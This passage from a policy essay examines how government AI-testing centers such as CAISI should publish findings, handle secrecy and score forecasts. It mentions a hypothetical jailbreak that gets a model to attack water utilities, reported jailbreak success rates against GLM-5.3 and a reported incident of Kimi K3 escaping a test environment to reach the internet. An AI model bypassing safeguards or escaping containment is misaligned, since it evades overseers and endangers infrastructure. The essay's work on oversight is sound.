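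GAO could test for deference more directly. Before each study, the sponsoring official would write down which answer they hoped for and seal the note. GAO or an inspector general should hold the notes so that the sponsor can't change them after seeing the findings. After 20 studies, an auditor would compare the notes with the findings. If independent analysts would support the official 70% of the time, the chance that they would do so in all 20 studies is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or less than 1 in 1,000. Perfect agreement wouldn't prove deference, because officials may be good at their jobs or may choose questions on which they are likely to be right. The 70% is also a guess, which the auditor could improve by having a second center repeat a few of the studies.

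## Decide what to publish and check past judgments

A sponsor that doesn't change a finding can still decide who reads it. That choice affects who can act on the finding and whether anyone notices errors in it. For example, RAND's 2024 study of biological attacks gave a base rate more than 100 times too low. Readers can catch the error because RAND also published the two numbers used to calculate the rate.

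A center can release its work in four forms, and a single study may need several of them.

| Form | Who can act on it | Who can correct it | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified report | Cleared officials who need it | Other cleared analysts | Little unless it leaks, but people at risk can't prepare |
| Company-confidential report | The developer and any officials the agreement names | Mostly the developer's staff, who have a stake in the result | A leak could help competitors, and users stay uninformed |
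| Public summary | Anyone, though often without enough detail to fix a flaw | Outsiders can question the conclusion but can't check the evidence | It can mislead if the sponsor chose what to include |
| Full publication | Anyone, including attackers | Anyone | It could reveal a method of attack or a trade secret |

Suppose a center finds a jailbreak that gets a model to attack water utilities' control systems. The developer needs the exact wording to block it, but nobody else does while the jailbreak still works. The utilities need to know what the model can do to their equipment, and officials need to know how soon a fix will arrive.

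Software researchers already do roughly this. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. A center could often wait much less time, because a developer can change a model's safeguards within hours. The center's agreement should set a date for the public summary and require any official who wants a delay to explain why in writing.

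### Arguments for and against secrecy

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. Hickok (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that classifying the cyber benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Secrecy also helps a center get access. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so a company that expects an embarrassing public report can stop cooperating. Anthropic showed METR evidence but wouldn't let METR publish it.

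People may also write more candidly for a small audience, though Sandia's managers toned down even a private letter.

The main harm of secrecy is that mistakes last longer, as belief in the missile gap did at RAND. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to contest a decision. De Mooy would give the developer the decision, the evidence and the reasoning, with narrow redactions, and let it appeal to another government authority.

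Export rules have divided information this way for decades, publishing technical thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures would barely help an attacker.

Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role. She adds that nobody can get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She may be right about the benchmark, but Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the wider framework produced an index of the withheld records.

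### What CAISI still publishes

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

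The government has hardly explained it. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Later that month Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary for the specific justification. ABC News reported that in November the White House still wasn't answering specific questions about the center.

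The center has continued to publish some research, although the same story said it had stopped. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three models since June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In November the center also released a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

All three models are Chinese. The emphasis on Chinese models predates the instruction, since the list's earlier assessments under the CAISI name cover DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. So the instruction may mainly have prevented a regular series on American models from starting, rather than ended an existing one.

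Some results for American models are still published indirectly, in reports about Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test of whether models can build attacks from known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If those scores are safe to publish there, it's hard to see why they would be dangerous in a report about an American model.

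Six days after that assessment came out, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its text gave only averages for the leading American models and didn't name them.

Selective release makes the public depend more on companies for information about their own products. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. They may well be right, but they work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The public can find a recent federal test of Claude's safeguards only in a report on a Chinese competitor.

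Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either. If officials ordered CAISI to leave these topics out, fear of helping attackers is a poor explanation for that decision.

When reports are published, outsiders can spot discrepancies between them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser test in the GLM-5.2 assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, a gap of almost three standard errors. The testers probably set up the two runs differently, but readers can ask about the gap only because both scores are public.

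Separate tests can also add information. UK AISI agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. But in longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was three months older. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the government's unreleased framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, such tests by foreign governments will be harder to get for American models before release.

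### What the Pentagon Papers cost RAND

A center also has to keep the secrets it accepts. In 1967 Defense Secretary McNamara ordered a history of American decisions on Vietnam. The history, later known as the Pentagon Papers, filled 47 volumes and 7,000 pages. Leslie Gelb and Morton Halperin, who supervised it, marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*, they added "Sensitive", which wasn't an official classification, to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment.

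RAND stored a set of the Pentagon Papers. Halperin testified at Daniel Ellsberg's trial that he had agreed with Henry Rowen, by then RAND's president, to keep the papers out of RAND's control system for top secret documents (Famous Trials, *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*). Another witness agreed that leaving them out of the top secret register was inconsistent with RAND's security manual. The arrangement limited how many people knew about the papers, but it also bypassed the ordinary checks on where they were.

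In March 1969 Ellsberg signed a promise not to reproduce the documents. That October he began photocopying them at night in an advertising office with help from Anthony Russo, who had worked on RAND's Viet Cong interviews. Ellsberg gave material to Senator William Fulbright, who didn't make it public. The New York Times began publishing the papers in June 1971, after Ellsberg had left RAND for MIT. A judge dismissed the criminal case in May 1973 because of government misconduct, including an illegal break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist (UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*).

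Defense Secretary Melvin Laird quickly ordered the Air Force to take control of RAND's classified documents. Rowen soon left as RAND's president, which many people blamed on the leak. RAND kept its Air Force contract, but it lost control of its files and, for a while, its sponsor's trust, which is serious for a center whose main advantage is access.

Publishing the Pentagon Papers seems to have done little damage to national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publication in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign of a real threat from it. But Ellsberg had held back four volumes on peace negotiations. A center can't count on the next leaker being so selective, and leaked model weights could do much more harm than a leaked history of past decisions.

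A center working on AI should therefore log every sensitive document and model, even when a senior official asks for a private arrangement. It should also resist classifying material that is merely embarrassing, because staff who see secrecy used that way may take real secrets less seriously.

### A public scale for protecting model weights

In May 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which shows how much a center can influence companies without secret information or legal power. They described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

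Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Nevo and colleagues didn't think any company could reach level 5 at the time, and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

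The scale gave companies and governments a common way to state security goals. Google DeepMind used it in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, which recommended stronger protection for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks. In March 2025, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI made level 3 the minimum. The final version, that July, instead required developers to say which kinds of attackers they were guarding against.

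Adopting the scale is much easier than reaching a level on it, and outsiders usually can't check whether a company has reached one. Classifying the report would have been worse, though, because most people who protect weights work for companies and have no clearance. The list of 38 methods could have helped a careless thief a little, but it didn't reveal any particular company's weaknesses.

### JASON's view of general AI in 2017

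In January 2017 JASON, the group of academic scientists that had doubted the bombing of North Vietnam, advised the Pentagon on AI in a report that MITRE, which managed the group at the time, prepared for release. The scientists wrote that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks had "jolted" the field since 2010 (Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017)).

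They were much less impressed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), the effort to build machines that can do any task a human can. They saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" and thought the field's fame was out of proportion to its size and success, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that they also called fears of an existential threat "at best uninformed". They advised the Pentagon to keep its own work on AGI modest.

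This view was still common almost three years later, when the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported general agreement among experts that AGI was many decades away.

It has aged badly. In CAISI's tests by July 2026, GPT-5.5 alone answered 95% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, solved all 30 problems from a mathematics contest for advanced high school students, fixed 81% of a set of real software problems and completed 70% of a set of difficult hacking challenges. Public models have improved since then. They still can't do everything a human can, but their range is far beyond anything JASON saw signs of.

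The scientists looked for progress toward AGI among the few researchers who used that term, but that progress came from the neural networks they had praised. In June 2017, five months after their report came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design used in today's large language models.

Their judgment about existential threats is also less well supported now. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. After an incident like that, it is no longer fair to call people who worry about losing control of AI "uninformed," though the incident doesn't show that AI will destroy humanity.

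JASON was right about something else. It warned that neural networks were hard to verify, debug and maintain, and they still are.

A scheduled review might not have caught the mistake quickly. If JASON had looked again in early 2019, it would probably have found that most experts still agreed with its judgment. A better plan would also have named an event that should prompt a new review, such as one system doing many unrelated language tasks without being retrained for each, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020.

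### Keep score of forecasts

Nobody can grade JASON's view of AGI precisely, because it included no date or probability. Words alone are a poor substitute for numerical odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked the colleagues who had approved that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

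A forecast also needs clear definitions. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, RAND deliberately avoided a precise definition of AI to stay flexible. That was reasonable for a broad review of the Pentagon's readiness, but no one could score a forecast written that way.

A center could keep a list of dated forecasts like the one below. The probabilities are invented. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts.

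| Forecast made on January 15, 2027 | Probability | Check on | Check sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose weights anyone can download completes The Last Ones in at least 9 of 10 attempts | 60% | January 15, 2028 | A new one succeeds in 5 of 10 |
| Such models trail the best closed models in cyber skill by less than 4 months | 30% | July 15, 2027 | A leading developer releases its weights |
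| A developer confirms that someone stole a frontier model's weights | 5% | January 15, 2028 | A government reports an attempted theft |

UK AISI has done something similar for the question in the second row. When it estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, it also published its earlier internal estimate for such models, 6 to 10 months, which let readers see that the gap had narrowed.

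A simple way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the probability the center gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens after a center gave it a 5% chance, the score is 0.90. A center that had said 30% would get 0.49, and one that always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance happen about 1 time in 20.

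The center should also check whether its probabilities match how often things happen. If it makes 20 separate forecasts at 80%, about 16 should come true. If only 13 do, that could easily be bad luck. But if 80% was the right figure, there would be only about a 1 in 400 chance that 10 or fewer would come true, so a result that low would mean the center is overconfident.

Warnings are harder to score, because a good one may prevent the event. If a center says a model is likely to help attackers shut down a power grid and officials restrict the model, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the center was wrong. The center should therefore state what it expects with and without the restriction. It should also make forecasts that the decision won't affect, such as what similar models will be able to do in six months.

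The center should score its classified forecasts too. GAO could hold the originals so that nobody can edit them later, while the center publishes the number of classified forecasts and their average score. When a forecast no longer needs protection, the center should release it whether or not it came true.

Critics can use a public record of errors against a center, which may respond by forecasting only things that are nearly certain. The sponsor can prevent this by choosing some of the questions itself and comparing the center's scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend continues. The sponsor shouldn't penalize a center for one miss. For each large error, the center should publish what it believed, what happened, which assumption failed and which of its other reports rely on the same assumption. It should also send the correction to every official who received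 the original.
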